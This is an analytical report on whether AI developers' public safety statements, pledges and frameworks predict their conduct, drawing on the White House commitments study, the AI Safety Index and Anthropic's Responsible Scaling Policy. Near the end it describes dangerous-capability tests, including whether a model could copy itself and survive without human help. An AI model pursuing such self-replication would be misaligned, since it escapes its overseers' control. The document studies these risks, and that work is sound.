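# Do AI Companies' Public Statements Predict How They Deploy AI and Practise Safety?

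## What companies say, what they do, and how to compare the two

A handful of companies build the most capable AI systems. In blog posts, policy documents, interviews and testimony to legislators, they describe how dangerous the technology could become, what precautions they take, and whether AI will help workers or replace them. Governments, investors, customers and job applicants read these statements partly to predict whether a company will hold back a dangerous model, keep funding safety research, or support the kind of law it has called for. We can partly answer these questions from the companies' records, because several have been making public promises long enough to have kept some and broken others.

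Nine developers come up most often:

- OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it.
- Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and presents itself as a company focused on safety.
- Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, makes Gemini.
- Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, became known in AI for its Llama models, which it released with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and alter them.
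- xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok. It now goes by SpaceXAI, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, though most of the evidence on it uses the older name.
- Mistral, in France, is the leading European developer and also releases open weights.
- DeepSeek is a Chinese developer of open-weight models.
- Alibaba Cloud, part of the Chinese retail and technology group Alibaba, makes the Qwen models.
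- Z.ai, also Chinese, makes the GLM models.

### Kinds of statement

A company's statements differ in how much they constrain what it does. Public framing, the way a company describes its aims, its products and their risks, may not constrain it at all. In 2018 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, called AI more profound than electricity or fire, a remark consistent with almost anything Google might do next. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026), a study of 75 safety documents from three AI companies, opens with the remark as an example of language that makes the technology's course look natural and unavoidable.

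Predictions are easier to test. If a chief executive forecasts that AI will take over a given share of office work by a given year, events can prove the forecast wrong. But a wrong forecast is a mistake rather than a broken promise, and the company making the forecast is often selling the product that would fulfil it.

A commitment is a public statement that a company will or will not do a specified thing. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, for example, leading developers pledged to write safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its strongest models and what it will do if they prove dangerous. These frameworks are now the developers' most detailed commitments. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework. They usually define capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous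 ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards or stop. Some also contain a competitor clause, which lets the company relax its rules depending on what rivals do.

Legal filings carry the most risk for the speaker, because a false statement to a court, a regulator or investors can bring penalties that a false blog post usually does not. State laws in California, New York and Illinois are now moving some safety promises from the voluntary group into the legal one.

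### Conduct that outsiders can and cannot see

Outsiders can check when a model was released, read a contract announcement, look up a company's position on a bill and compare two versions of a policy. They can also notice when a company fails to publish something. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google was late in publishing the technical report for Gemini 2.5 and its model card (also called a system card), the report on testing and safeguards that developers publish with a model. Stanford University (2025) reports that British lawmakers questioned Google's delay because the company had publicly committed to releasing those documents.

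Companies keep much other information private. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. They disclosed least about training data, the computing power used in training, how customers use the models, and how that use affects the economy. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may come from changes to the index, since the researchers rewrote many indicators and added companies, including xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. But some of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer and one of the more open companies in the group, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. These gaps make some promises harder to check than others. Anyone can check whether a system card came out on time, but checking a promise that AI will benefit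 everyone requires information about use and impact that the companies mostly don't disclose.

Outsiders learn about some of a company's conduct only because the company tells them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly set of grades from a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, relies partly on a survey of the companies. Only OpenAI explained how its outside safety tests fit with its own staff's use of new models, and it indicated that outside testers finished only after a period of broad internal use. The institute then recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use beforehand. Companies that did not answer gave critics nothing so specific to object to, so a candid company can end up with a worse-looking record.

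### Three questions to put to a statement

Asking whether a company's public statements predict its conduct can mean asking any of three questions: whether the company kept its word, whether companies that make a statement behave more safely than those that don't, and whether a change in wording comes before a change in conduct, early enough to serve as a warning. People often treat these as one question, but the answer can be yes to one and no to another.

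A company can break a promise and still rank above its rivals, because promise-keeping is judged against the company's own past statements, while ranking compares it with other companies. In 2026 Anthropic failed to keep its word when it weakened its earlier pledge to pause development on its own if its models became too dangerous. One of the institute's reviewers judged that this retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Yet in the same edition of the index, Anthropic came first of nine companies overall, and its framework earned the highest grade. Mistral and DeepSeek came last, though they had broken no safety framework commitments because they had never published a framework.

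The index also allows a rough test of whether companies that make one kind of statement, a published safety framework, are safer than those that don't. Its overall score runs from 0 to 4.3. One of its six domains, Current Harms, is meant to measure outcomes rather than promises. It covers results on safety benchmarks, protection of users' data, serious incidents and military use.

| Company | Published safety framework | Overall score | Current Harms grade |
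|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | 2.66 | B- |
| OpenAI | Yes | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | Yes | 1.32 | D- |
| Z.ai | No | 0.88 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.87 | C- |
| xAI | Yes | 0.65 | F |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | D- |
| Mistral | No | 0.33 | F |

Pairing each of the five companies that have a framework with each of the four that don't gives 20 pairs. The company with the framework has the higher overall score in 18 of them, but that score favours companies with frameworks because reviewers grade the frameworks as part of it. On Current Harms alone, the company with the framework scores higher in 13 pairs, lower in five and the same in two. Guessing would be right about half the time. A published framework therefore seems to help predict outcomes, but much less than the overall scores suggest, and with only nine companies, a single regrading could shift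 the result.

There are also reasons to distrust the index. Seven reviewers assigned the grades without fixed weights for the indicators, and not every reviewer graded every domain. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its worries. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models. It told Axios that its customers decide how to adapt a model and can build in the controls their setting requires, while outsiders can scrutinise the model itself. The objection is partly persuasive on publication and process, where the index rewards practices that suit a company controlling its own product. It is a weaker answer to Mistral's poor results on safety benchmarks, which test the model as released.

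Testing whether a company's statements give warning of its later decisions requires dates for both. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) provides them for OpenAI's statements, with yearly counts of key terms in 424 articles posted on the company's website between December 2015 and July 2025. "Safe" and its variants appeared 24 times in 2021, 64 times in 2022, 384 times in 2023 and 687 times in 2024. "Risk" rose from 12 to 386 over the same years, while "ethics" never exceeded seven mentions in a year. These are raw counts, so they would also rise if the company simply published more. The study also doesn't match the terms with later decisions, so it can't show whether the statements predicted them.

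Matching changes in companies' wording to changes in their conduct would mean counting four things: wording changes followed by a change in conduct, wording changes followed by none, conduct changes with no earlier change in wording, and periods with neither. Anecdotes about revealing edits supply only the first count. An edit that appears on the same day as a new policy can't help anyone forecast that policy, even if it looks revealing afterwards.

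### Why talk can be cheap

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for a statement that the speaker can make as easily when it is false as when it is true. Such a statement may still be true, and it can be useful. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much cheap talk can convey when a better-informed sender sends a message to a receiver, who then takes an action that affects them both. The sender ends up reporting only a broad range that contains the truth, and the message can be more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

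Suppose, for example, that a company knows how dangerous its new model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while a regulator knows only that every value is equally likely. The regulator will set restrictions on the same scale to match the danger it expects, but the company wants them 0.1 lighter than the danger warrants. The company therefore can't credibly report the exact figure. If the regulator believed the report, the company would gain by understating the danger by 0.1. The regulator would expect that and correct for it, the company would understate the danger further, and the regulator would soon learn nothing from the figure.

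The company can still credibly send a coarser message, saying only whether the danger is below or above 0.7. The regulator then sets restrictions at the middle of the reported band, which is 0.35 for "below" and 0.85 for "above". If the true danger is exactly 0.7, the company would like restrictions of 0.6, which is 0.25 away from either response. It therefore prefers the lighter response when the danger is below 0.7 and the stricter one when it is above, so it has no reason to lie. With this conflict of interest, the company can credibly distinguish at most two bands. If it wanted restrictions lighter than the regulator wants by 0.25 or more, the regulator could learn nothing from its messages.

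MIT OpenCourseWare's *Lecture 4 Cheap Talk* explains that a sender can reveal everything to a receiver who shares its interests, but can convey nothing to one whose interests are directly opposed. The lecture also covers a sender who wants the same reaction whatever the truth is. A company that wants the public to think it careful, whether or not it is, is in a similar position. If one phrase earned more trust than the others, every such company would use it, and the phrase would no longer show which companies are careful.

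Most company statements carry some risk if they are false, because researchers can test a released model, employees can leak, and a company can be caught lying about its own safety tests. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, describes a range from pure cheap talk, where lying has no penalty, to verifiable disclosure, where a speaker can withhold facts but can't lie. A slogan about benefiting humanity is close to cheap talk, while a system card whose results outsiders can reproduce is close to verifiable disclosure.

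### Four ways to make a statement costly

A costly signal is a statement or act that burdens an insincere speaker more than a sincere one. That difference matters more than the size of either burden. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, makes the related point that an AI developer's declaration of ethical intent is informative only if the companies that make it reliably behave differently from those that don't. Rosenstock's practical test is how hard it would be to send the signal without doing what it stands for.

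Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, sorts costly signals into four types, according to whether the sender incurs the cost now or later and whether the cost depends on what the sender does afterward. Quek wrote about states threatening war. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the same four types to AI in its 2023 report *Decoding Intentions*. The examples here are adapted from that report.

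| Signal | When the company pays | Does the price depend on later conduct? | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, it pays only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk cost | Now | No | Building a facility for testing models |
| Instalment cost | Over time | No | Keeping up checks that let others verify its systems |
| Reducible cost | Now | Yes, it earns the money back by following through | Investing in models whose workings people can interpret |

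In the last row, a company pays for research into interpretable models upfront. The research makes it cheaper to examine its models carefully later, so a company that does this recovers some of the money it would waste by skipping the examination.

Real signals often combine these types of cost. In Quek's example of an American nuclear base abroad, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an instalment cost. Similarly, a company's test laboratory has a sunk cost in its building and an instalment cost in its annual payroll. Anthropic's early delay in releasing Claude fits the instalment type best, because the company gave up revenue for as long as the delay lasted.

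Tied hands deserve the most attention, because an ordinary pledge belongs in that category only if somebody, such as customers, staff or regulators, will punish the company for breaking it. If nobody is watching, the same pledge is cheap talk. A competitor clause also reduces the penalty for breaking a pledge, because it gives the company an excuse in advance.

Quek tested the four types on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory, with a signal that cost 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat. All four types raised credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did when it was low. This is evidence about what people believe, and their beliefs can be wrong. In an earlier experiment that Quek describes, players with stronger resolve were more likely to pay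 a sunk cost, so paying it was a sign of resolve, but their opponents were no more likely to give way when it was paid.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. The paper is about whether the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI against them, but its reasoning also applies to companies. The first weakness is a power shift, where a penalty that looked large when a promise was made may look small once breaking the promise is worth far more. Sunk and instalment costs are especially vulnerable to this, since a sender planning to cheat will gladly bear them for the chance to cheat later. Similarly, a company that means to race ahead may fund a safety laboratory to gain trust. The second weakness is type shift, where the sender changes. A sincere pledge can fail to predict a company's later behaviour because the people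 in charge leave or come to want other things.

### How much a pledge should move a forecast

In a hypothetical example, 100 companies each have a dangerous model ready for release, and 20 of them will delay it. The base rate of delay is 20%, which is the forecast to make for each company before hearing any statement.

Now suppose that a pledge to delay is easy to make, so that 90% of the companies that will delay make it, and so do 60% of those that won't. Then 66 companies pledge, and 18 of them, or 27%, will delay. The pledge has raised the estimate by seven points, from 20%. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a company that will delay is to make the pledge than one that won't, is 90 divided by 60, or 1.5.

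Fewer companies make a pledge that requires a sacrifice. Suppose 20 of 100 companies will delay, and 60% of them make such a pledge, compared with 10% of the other 80. The pledge then comes from 12 companies that will delay and eight that won't, so 60% of the companies making it will delay. The likelihood ratio is 6. This pledge is far more informative than one that requires no sacrifice, even though fewer of the companies that will delay make it, because so few of the others do.

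To update a probability, forecasters convert it to odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by a ratio of 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a probability of 60%. Forecasters can multiply in further signals if each adds something new, so a pledge that a company repeats in five blog posts counts only once.

Declining to make a pledge is also evidence of what a company will do, and it can be stronger evidence than making one when nearly every company makes that pledge. In the example, 34 companies decline the pledge that is easy to make, and only two of them, about 6%, will delay. When a company doesn't make the hard pledge, the estimated chance that it will delay falls only to 10%, because many careful companies never make that pledge.

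Nobody knows the true ratios for real AI pledges. To measure one, a researcher would need enough companies that had faced the choice, some with the pledge and some without it. It is easier to score forecasts after the event. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counting a kept pledge as 1 and a broken one as 0, so lower is better. Suppose companies keep four of ten pledges. Someone who forecasts 40% every time is off by 0.6 on each kept pledge and 0.4 on each broken one, for a score of 0.24. Someone who trusts the companies and forecasts 90% every time scores 0.49, which is worse than the 0.25 they would get by forecasting 50% every time.

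Both of these forecasters treat all pledges alike. A third might notice that five of the ten pledges are costly, and forecast a 60% chance that each of those is kept and a 20% chance for each of the others. If these forecasts are right on average, with companies keeping three of the costly pledges and one of the others, the third forecaster scores 0.20. Using the statements as well as the base rate therefore gives a real but small improvement, from 0.24 to 0.20.

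### What spoils such tests

These comparisons depend on being able to tell whether a company kept a pledge, and the wording often makes that impossible. De and colleagues found that the safety documents they read spread responsibility across companies, users and governments without making clear who would answer for a failure. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued calls for a pause within days of each other. Both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development if several well-resourced companies in several countries stopped together on verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute observes that neither proposal defined what would trigger the pause, what would end it, or who would decide. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) concludes that future commitments need clear definitions and some means of public verification.

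Companies also revise their voluntary commitments on their own authority, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes in a review of AI governance, and competition pushes the revisions towards weaker standards. Wilfley and colleagues found a small example in the Internet Archive, where OpenAI's 2023 article "Planning for AGI and beyond" was first filed under "Safety & Alignment" and later under "Safety" alone. That edit may mean nothing. The larger problem is that a company can rewrite a rule and then comply with the new version, even if it is breaking the version people had relied on. A grader has to choose one version, say which, and have a dated copy of it.

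Many safety promises are also conditional on something that hasn't happened yet. If a company promises to halt at a certain capability threshold and no model has reached it, the promise is neither kept nor broken. Counting it as kept inflates the company's record. Suppose a company has made ten pledges, kept two, broken two, and never had to act on the other six. It can claim that 80% of its pledges are unbroken, but it has kept only half of those that have been tested. The institute's reviewers add that companies rarely state thresholds as numbers, and usually run the tests and decide whether a model has crossed a threshold themselves.

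Secrecy affects some comparisons more than others. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't check companies' claims independently and has to assume that official reports are true. It also can't always tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little. For instance, it does not grade spending on protecting model weights from theft, because companies rarely publish those figures.

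Selection is the easiest of these problems to miss, because every item on a selected list may be accurate. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page on a forum for the effective altruism movement, carries a summary of the case against Anthropic. The summary lists safety commitments that the company's leaders allegedly broke or quietly dropped, and impressions they allegedly gave to early investors and staff, among them that Anthropic would release only "second-best" models. If the charges are true, they matter to anyone deciding whether to trust those leaders. But a list of broken promises doesn't show what share of all promises were broken, since ten out of 12 and ten out of 100 would produce the same list. Companies select in the other direction when they publicise the commitments they have met. An impression given privately to an investor also isn't a public commitment, so mixing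 the two changes what the list measures. The remedy for both kinds of selection is to write down the full set of promises before looking up what became of each one.

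## Scores for keeping commitments

The commitments AI companies made to the White House are close to a full list of promises that researchers can check one by one. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. All 16 accepted essentially the same eight commitments. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani looked for evidence that each company had done what it promised.

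### How the White House scores work

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each quoting the original text. The commitment on risks to society, for instance, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. With 16 companies, that made 480 scoring decisions. A company earned a point for an indicator if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had met it. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, so each company controlled the evidence used to score it.

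Two of the researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), compared with about half if they had answered at random. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83.3%), followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple came last with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies did much better on some commitments than on others:

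| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can identify them | 92% |
| Reporting publicly on what models can do, their limits and their risks | 64% |
| Researching risks to society, including to privacy and children | 55% |
| Sharing information about risks with other companies and governments | 53% |
| Red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find dangerous behaviour | 35% |
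| Applying AI to major social problems and teaching people about it | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protecting model weights (a model's trained parameters) from theft | 17% or 23% |

The last row has two figures because the paper gives 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, a company that sells data-analysis software. The scoring tables give Palantir all three points for protecting model weights because it doesn't develop frontier models and so has none to protect, which produces the average of 22.9%. Elsewhere the paper counts Palantir among 11 companies that scored zero, which lowers the average to 17%. The lower figure is better because Palantir had shown no evidence of protecting anything. The abstract published in the conference proceedings also uses 17%, and it puts the overall average at 52% rather than 53%.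 Removing Palantir's three points lowers that overall average only slightly, from 53.3% to 52.7%.

### Which companies scored well

Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, while those that signed in September averaged 44.6%.

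These comparisons are nearly the same, however, because six of the seven July signatories are the forum's six members. The seventh, a start-up called Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September group's average. One company is too little evidence to settle the matter, but there is no sign here that signing early goes with better conduct once forum membership is taken into account.

Forum membership also earned points directly, because the forum has a channel for sharing information about risks and the researchers accepted membership as evidence for two of the 30 indicators. Dropping both indicators narrows the gap between members and non-members only from 34 percentage points to 30, so most of the gap must have another cause. An obvious candidate is that the members include the richest and most closely watched developers.

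### What the White House scores miss

A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept its promise, not that they found the promise broken. Only one of the eight commitments, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company may guard its model weights well but prefer not to describe its defences to potential thieves. The 17% average is therefore poor evidence that weights are badly protected, though it does show that outsiders can't confirm the promise. The researchers also note that at least one company met each indicator on weight security, so some disclosure is evidently possible.

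Other scores are too generous. Half of the companies don't make models that produce audio or images, yet they received full credit for marking such content. Anthropic got four of its 24 points this way, and Palantir got seven of its 14 points for promises that did not apply to it. If only the applicable indicators counted, Anthropic would score 77% instead of 80%, and Palantir 30% instead of 47%.

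Yes-or-no scoring also gives weak and strong efforts the same credit. In Transformer's 2024 article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, but often weakly. He noted that OpenAI's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, excluded problems with its models. Wang's team gave OpenAI the point for including AI systems in its bounty, citing a 2023 company document. The article also repeats a *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had rushed its internal testing of GPT-4o into a single week. OpenAI scored 100% on red-teaming. Its flagship model at the study's cut-off was the later o1, but the scoring would not have penalised a rushed test that covered the right subjects.

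The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The companies sometimes judged themselves even more leniently. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers required sharing beyond public disclosure.

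The commitments the companies signed were also narrow in scope. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful overall than any model then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The September version covered models more powerful than the signing company's own best model. A company's promises did not apply until it released a model above the relevant threshold. To deal with this, the researchers scored each company's flagship model at the end of 2024. That choice is sensible, but it may hold some companies to promises that did not yet apply.

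The study's larger problem for predicting conduct is that it has no comparison group. It doesn't cover companies that declined to sign or score the signatories' conduct before July 2023. For example, all 16 companies reported what their models can do, but companies selling models have a commercial reason to advertise those abilities even without a promise to the White House. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report after six months, partly to show whether signing changed what they did.

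### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index does include companies that made few promises. The Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Its seven reviewers grade against absolute standards instead of ranking the companies against each other. The institute averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domain grades, so a domain with four indicators counts as much as one with ten.

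The numerical scores are safer to use than the letter grades, because the index lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in its table and a C+ in its text. Even the highest score, Anthropic's 2.66, is well short of a B (3.0).

The index also serves the institute's campaign for stricter control of AI. Its aim, according to its two-page summary, is "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Axios reported that when this edition came out, the institute's chair, Max Tegmark, said AI companies were "sprinting toward a cliff". The institute recruits the outside reviewers and keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether one or two harsh graders lowered a company's score. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) notes that Elon Musk supported the institute in its early years, though this doesn't seem to have helped his company xAI, which scored 0.65.

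Companies have said little in reply. After the previous edition, in December 2025, Google DeepMind promised to keep innovating on safety as its models improve, and xAI sent what looked like an automated message that read "Legacy media lies." OpenAI told reporters that it shares its safety frameworks, tests and research to help raise industry standards, according to The American Bazaar.

### Can the best-ranked companies also be unreliable?

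In one of its index's main findings, the Future of Life Institute concludes that leaders' reassuring messages at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI diverge from commercial conduct and positions on legislation. It says this makes stated commitments "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank second and third in the index.

Both can be true, since a company can fall short of its own words and still outrank its rivals. But the conclusion about "commitments" is broader than the evidence for it. The reviewers' clearest example contrasts Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, who often warns about AI's dangers, with Google, which they found largely uncooperative on policy. Hassabis's warnings are public framing, not commitments about how Google will lobby. The example shows that a leader's tone is a poor guide to the parent company's politics,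 but not how often either company keeps specific promises.

Other entries in the index also suggest that leaders' public alarm about AI is a weak sign of how their companies practise safety. In a lawsuit against OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, Musk warned jurors that AI "could kill us all", but the index found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI. Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. No leader of the other eight companies signed it. Z.ai still received an F for Existential Safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

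Anthropic isn't among the three companies that the finding names, but its statements aren't necessarily reliable. The index also records that its leaders' warnings grew sharper while the company dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Anthropic's first place could be partly due to its statements too, since companies can gain credit on several indicators when their leaders speak publicly about catastrophic risk, or when they sign voluntary codes, endorse the superintelligence statement or answer the institute's own survey.

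Counting only Current Harms and Risk Assessment, the two domains that the institute defines by conduct, barely changes the companies' order. Risk Assessment covers tests that companies have carried out. With the letter grades converted to numbers, the two domains average 2.5 for Anthropic, 2.15 each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, 1.0 for Meta, 0.85 each for Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, 0.35 each for xAI and DeepSeek, and 0 for Mistral. Credit for statements therefore doesn't explain Anthropic's lead, though credit for disclosure might explain part of it, because the reviewers learn about most safety tests from the companies that ran them.

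### A small comparison of signers and non-signers

The index can also be used to compare companies that made a promise with companies that didn't. At the 2024 Seoul summit, seven of the nine companies agreed to publish a safety framework. By June 2026, five had done so, but Z.ai and Mistral had not. The other two, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, never signed the agreement and have no framework either.

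All five companies with a framework had signed the pledge, as had two of the four without one. The likelihood ratio is therefore 100% divided by 50%, or 2. Companies that signed were more likely to have a framework, but this is a modest signal from only nine companies. It also provides little evidence that the pledge changed anything, since Anthropic had published its framework in 2023, before the summit.

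Both companies that declined to sign are Chinese, which further complicates the comparison. The institute warns that Chinese developers may make fewer voluntary promises because they rely on government rules and technical standards instead. Companies that break national regulations in China can be fined or lose their licence, and even non-binding standards are often used in practice to judge compliance. DeepSeek's missing pledge is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness than an American company's would be.

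### Comparing websites, documents and chatbots

Moreno and Aaronson (2025), two researchers at George Washington University, tried to compare what companies say with what they do more directly. Their paper, *Do AI Chatbot Firms Practice What They Preach?*, reports "significant gaps between corporate rhetoric and practice" at OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek. The full text, which also circulated as *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025), describes three kinds of evidence.

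The researchers first read the four companies' websites. Google discussed responsible AI at length, while OpenAI wrote mostly about safety. DeepSeek did not mention responsible AI on its American site. None of the companies explained how its principles shaped the design of its chatbot or named anyone who would be accountable for harm.

Next, the researchers searched technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for words such as "fair", "privacy", "accountable" and "human rights". They found 391 matches in about 97,900 words, or 0.4%. Almost half were "safe" or "safety", and "human rights" never appeared. The paper gives the overall share as .004%, which is a hundred times too small, and a George Washington University press release, *Researchers Find Major Gaps Between AI Company Rhetoric and Responsible AI Reality* (2025), repeats the mistake.

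Finally, they asked each company's chatbot five questions, such as how its developers had trained it to respect users' rights or promote fairness. All four chatbots gave agreeable answers with few specifics.

Most of this evidence comes from what companies say, although the paper's title refers to comparing preaching with practice. The word counts don't measure how much careful safety work a technical report describes, since a report can describe such work in other words or use all the chosen words without describing any. DeepSeek's report had the fewest matches, 65, and more than half of those were for "open". Yet Aaronson and Moreno also credit DeepSeek with unusual openness, because it submitted its methods to peer review and gave other researchers enough information to replicate them. The OpenAI report they searched described GPT-4, but the chatbot they questioned ran on the newer GPT-4o.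 xAI is missing from the word count because it released its technical documents after the research had ended.

The chatbots' answers are weaker evidence still. A chatbot has no reliable knowledge of how its developer trained it, but it will produce a plausible account when asked. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge this problem but argue that the answers still reflect what the developers prioritised in training. They come closest to observing companies' conduct when they discuss privacy. All four chatbots said their developers had trained them to protect it, and the paper cites news reports that users' private conversations with ChatGPT and Grok had appeared in search engines.

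The same researchers addressed some of these weaknesses in a follow-up, *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2026). They stopped relying on word counts, added xAI's documents and put the same questions to an older and a newer model from each company. They also state that chatbots aren't designed to give verified information about themselves. This makes changes in the answers hard to interpret. For example, AI systems have responsibilities to users in Gemini 2.5's answers, whereas in Gemini 3's those responsibilities belong to developers and organisations. The answers alone can't show whether Google changed its policy between the two models or the newer model simply phrases things differently.

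### Do any of these scores test prediction?

The White House study is the only one of the three that starts with dated promises and then examines later results, so it helps answer whether companies keep their word. It can't show whether the promises distinguish careful companies from careless ones, because all 16 signed the same text. For the same reason, the wording can't explain why OpenAI scored 83% and Apple 13%.

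A company's signature would have given a forecaster little help. Forecasting the true average, a 53% chance of success, for each of the 480 pairs would have produced a Brier score of 0.249, practically the same as the 0.25 for forecasting 50% every time. Forecasting 74% for members of the Frontier Model Forum and 41% for everyone else would have improved the Brier score to 0.222. Knowing which company was speaking would therefore have helped more than knowing what companies in general had promised. Both forecasts rely on hindsight, because nobody had these averages in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the forum only in May 2024.

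A good record at the end of 2024 also did not predict whether a company would stand by its pledge to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the six highest scorers, and all four had weakened or abandoned such pledges by the 2026 index, though only companies that had made these pledges could weaken them.

Repeated editions of the index can also be used to test whether a company's rank at one date predicts its rank at the next. Fortune (2025) gives the order in December 2025 as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Seven months later the top three were the same, but Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. The December ranking correctly predicted that the top three would stay ahead of the rest, but it did not predict the order of the other five. Only five of the ten possible pairs among those five companies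 kept their order, which is what chance would produce.

Some of that shuffling may come from changes in the measurement. The 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and xAI did not return the survey for the first time. The index may also affect the conduct it measures. Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. If so, a rising score could mean that a company has become safer or that it has learned what the graders look for.

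A proper test of prediction would record what companies say and later measure what they do, using evidence the companies didn't write. Li (2025), in *AI Washing*, did this for claims about adopting AI rather than making it safe. Li used language models to measure how much American public companies talked about AI in calls with investors between 2016 and 2024, and compared that with their actual investment in AI, as shown by employees' CVs. The talk did not predict investment, even several years later, but the investment did predict later AI patents. Li's result doesn't show whether safety promises predict behaviour, partly because talking up AI to investors is easier than signing a specific commitment. The same method could test those promises if there were an outside record of safety work as good as the CVs.

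## Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's pledge to pause can be tested in a similar way, because the company has published nine dated versions of it. In September 2023, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it committed to stop building stronger models whenever its precautions fell behind. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, called this commitment perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy and said the company was adopting the policy unilaterally. Anthropic withdrew the commitment 29 months after first publishing the policy.

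### The rule as first written

In the original policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms. Claude 2, its model at the time, was ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as by helping someone make a biological weapon, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. A catastrophe meant something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

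Each level required two kinds of safeguard. Containment measures, mostly security against theft of the model's weights, had to be ready before Anthropic trained a model at that level. Deployment measures, such as red-teaming by experts and automatic detection of misuse, had to be ready before anyone used it. The rule for training then worked in four steps:

1. Anthropic tests a model for dangerous abilities each time its "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods, has grown fourfold, and at least every three months.
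2. If a test raises the alarm and the next level's containment measures are ready, Anthropic switches them on and continues.
3. If they aren't ready, it stops training and investigates whether the alarm was false.
4. After a false alarm, it writes better tests, amends the policy and resumes. After a real one, training stays stopped until the safeguards exist. If the model has already passed the dangerous level, Anthropic locks down the weights and considers deleting them.

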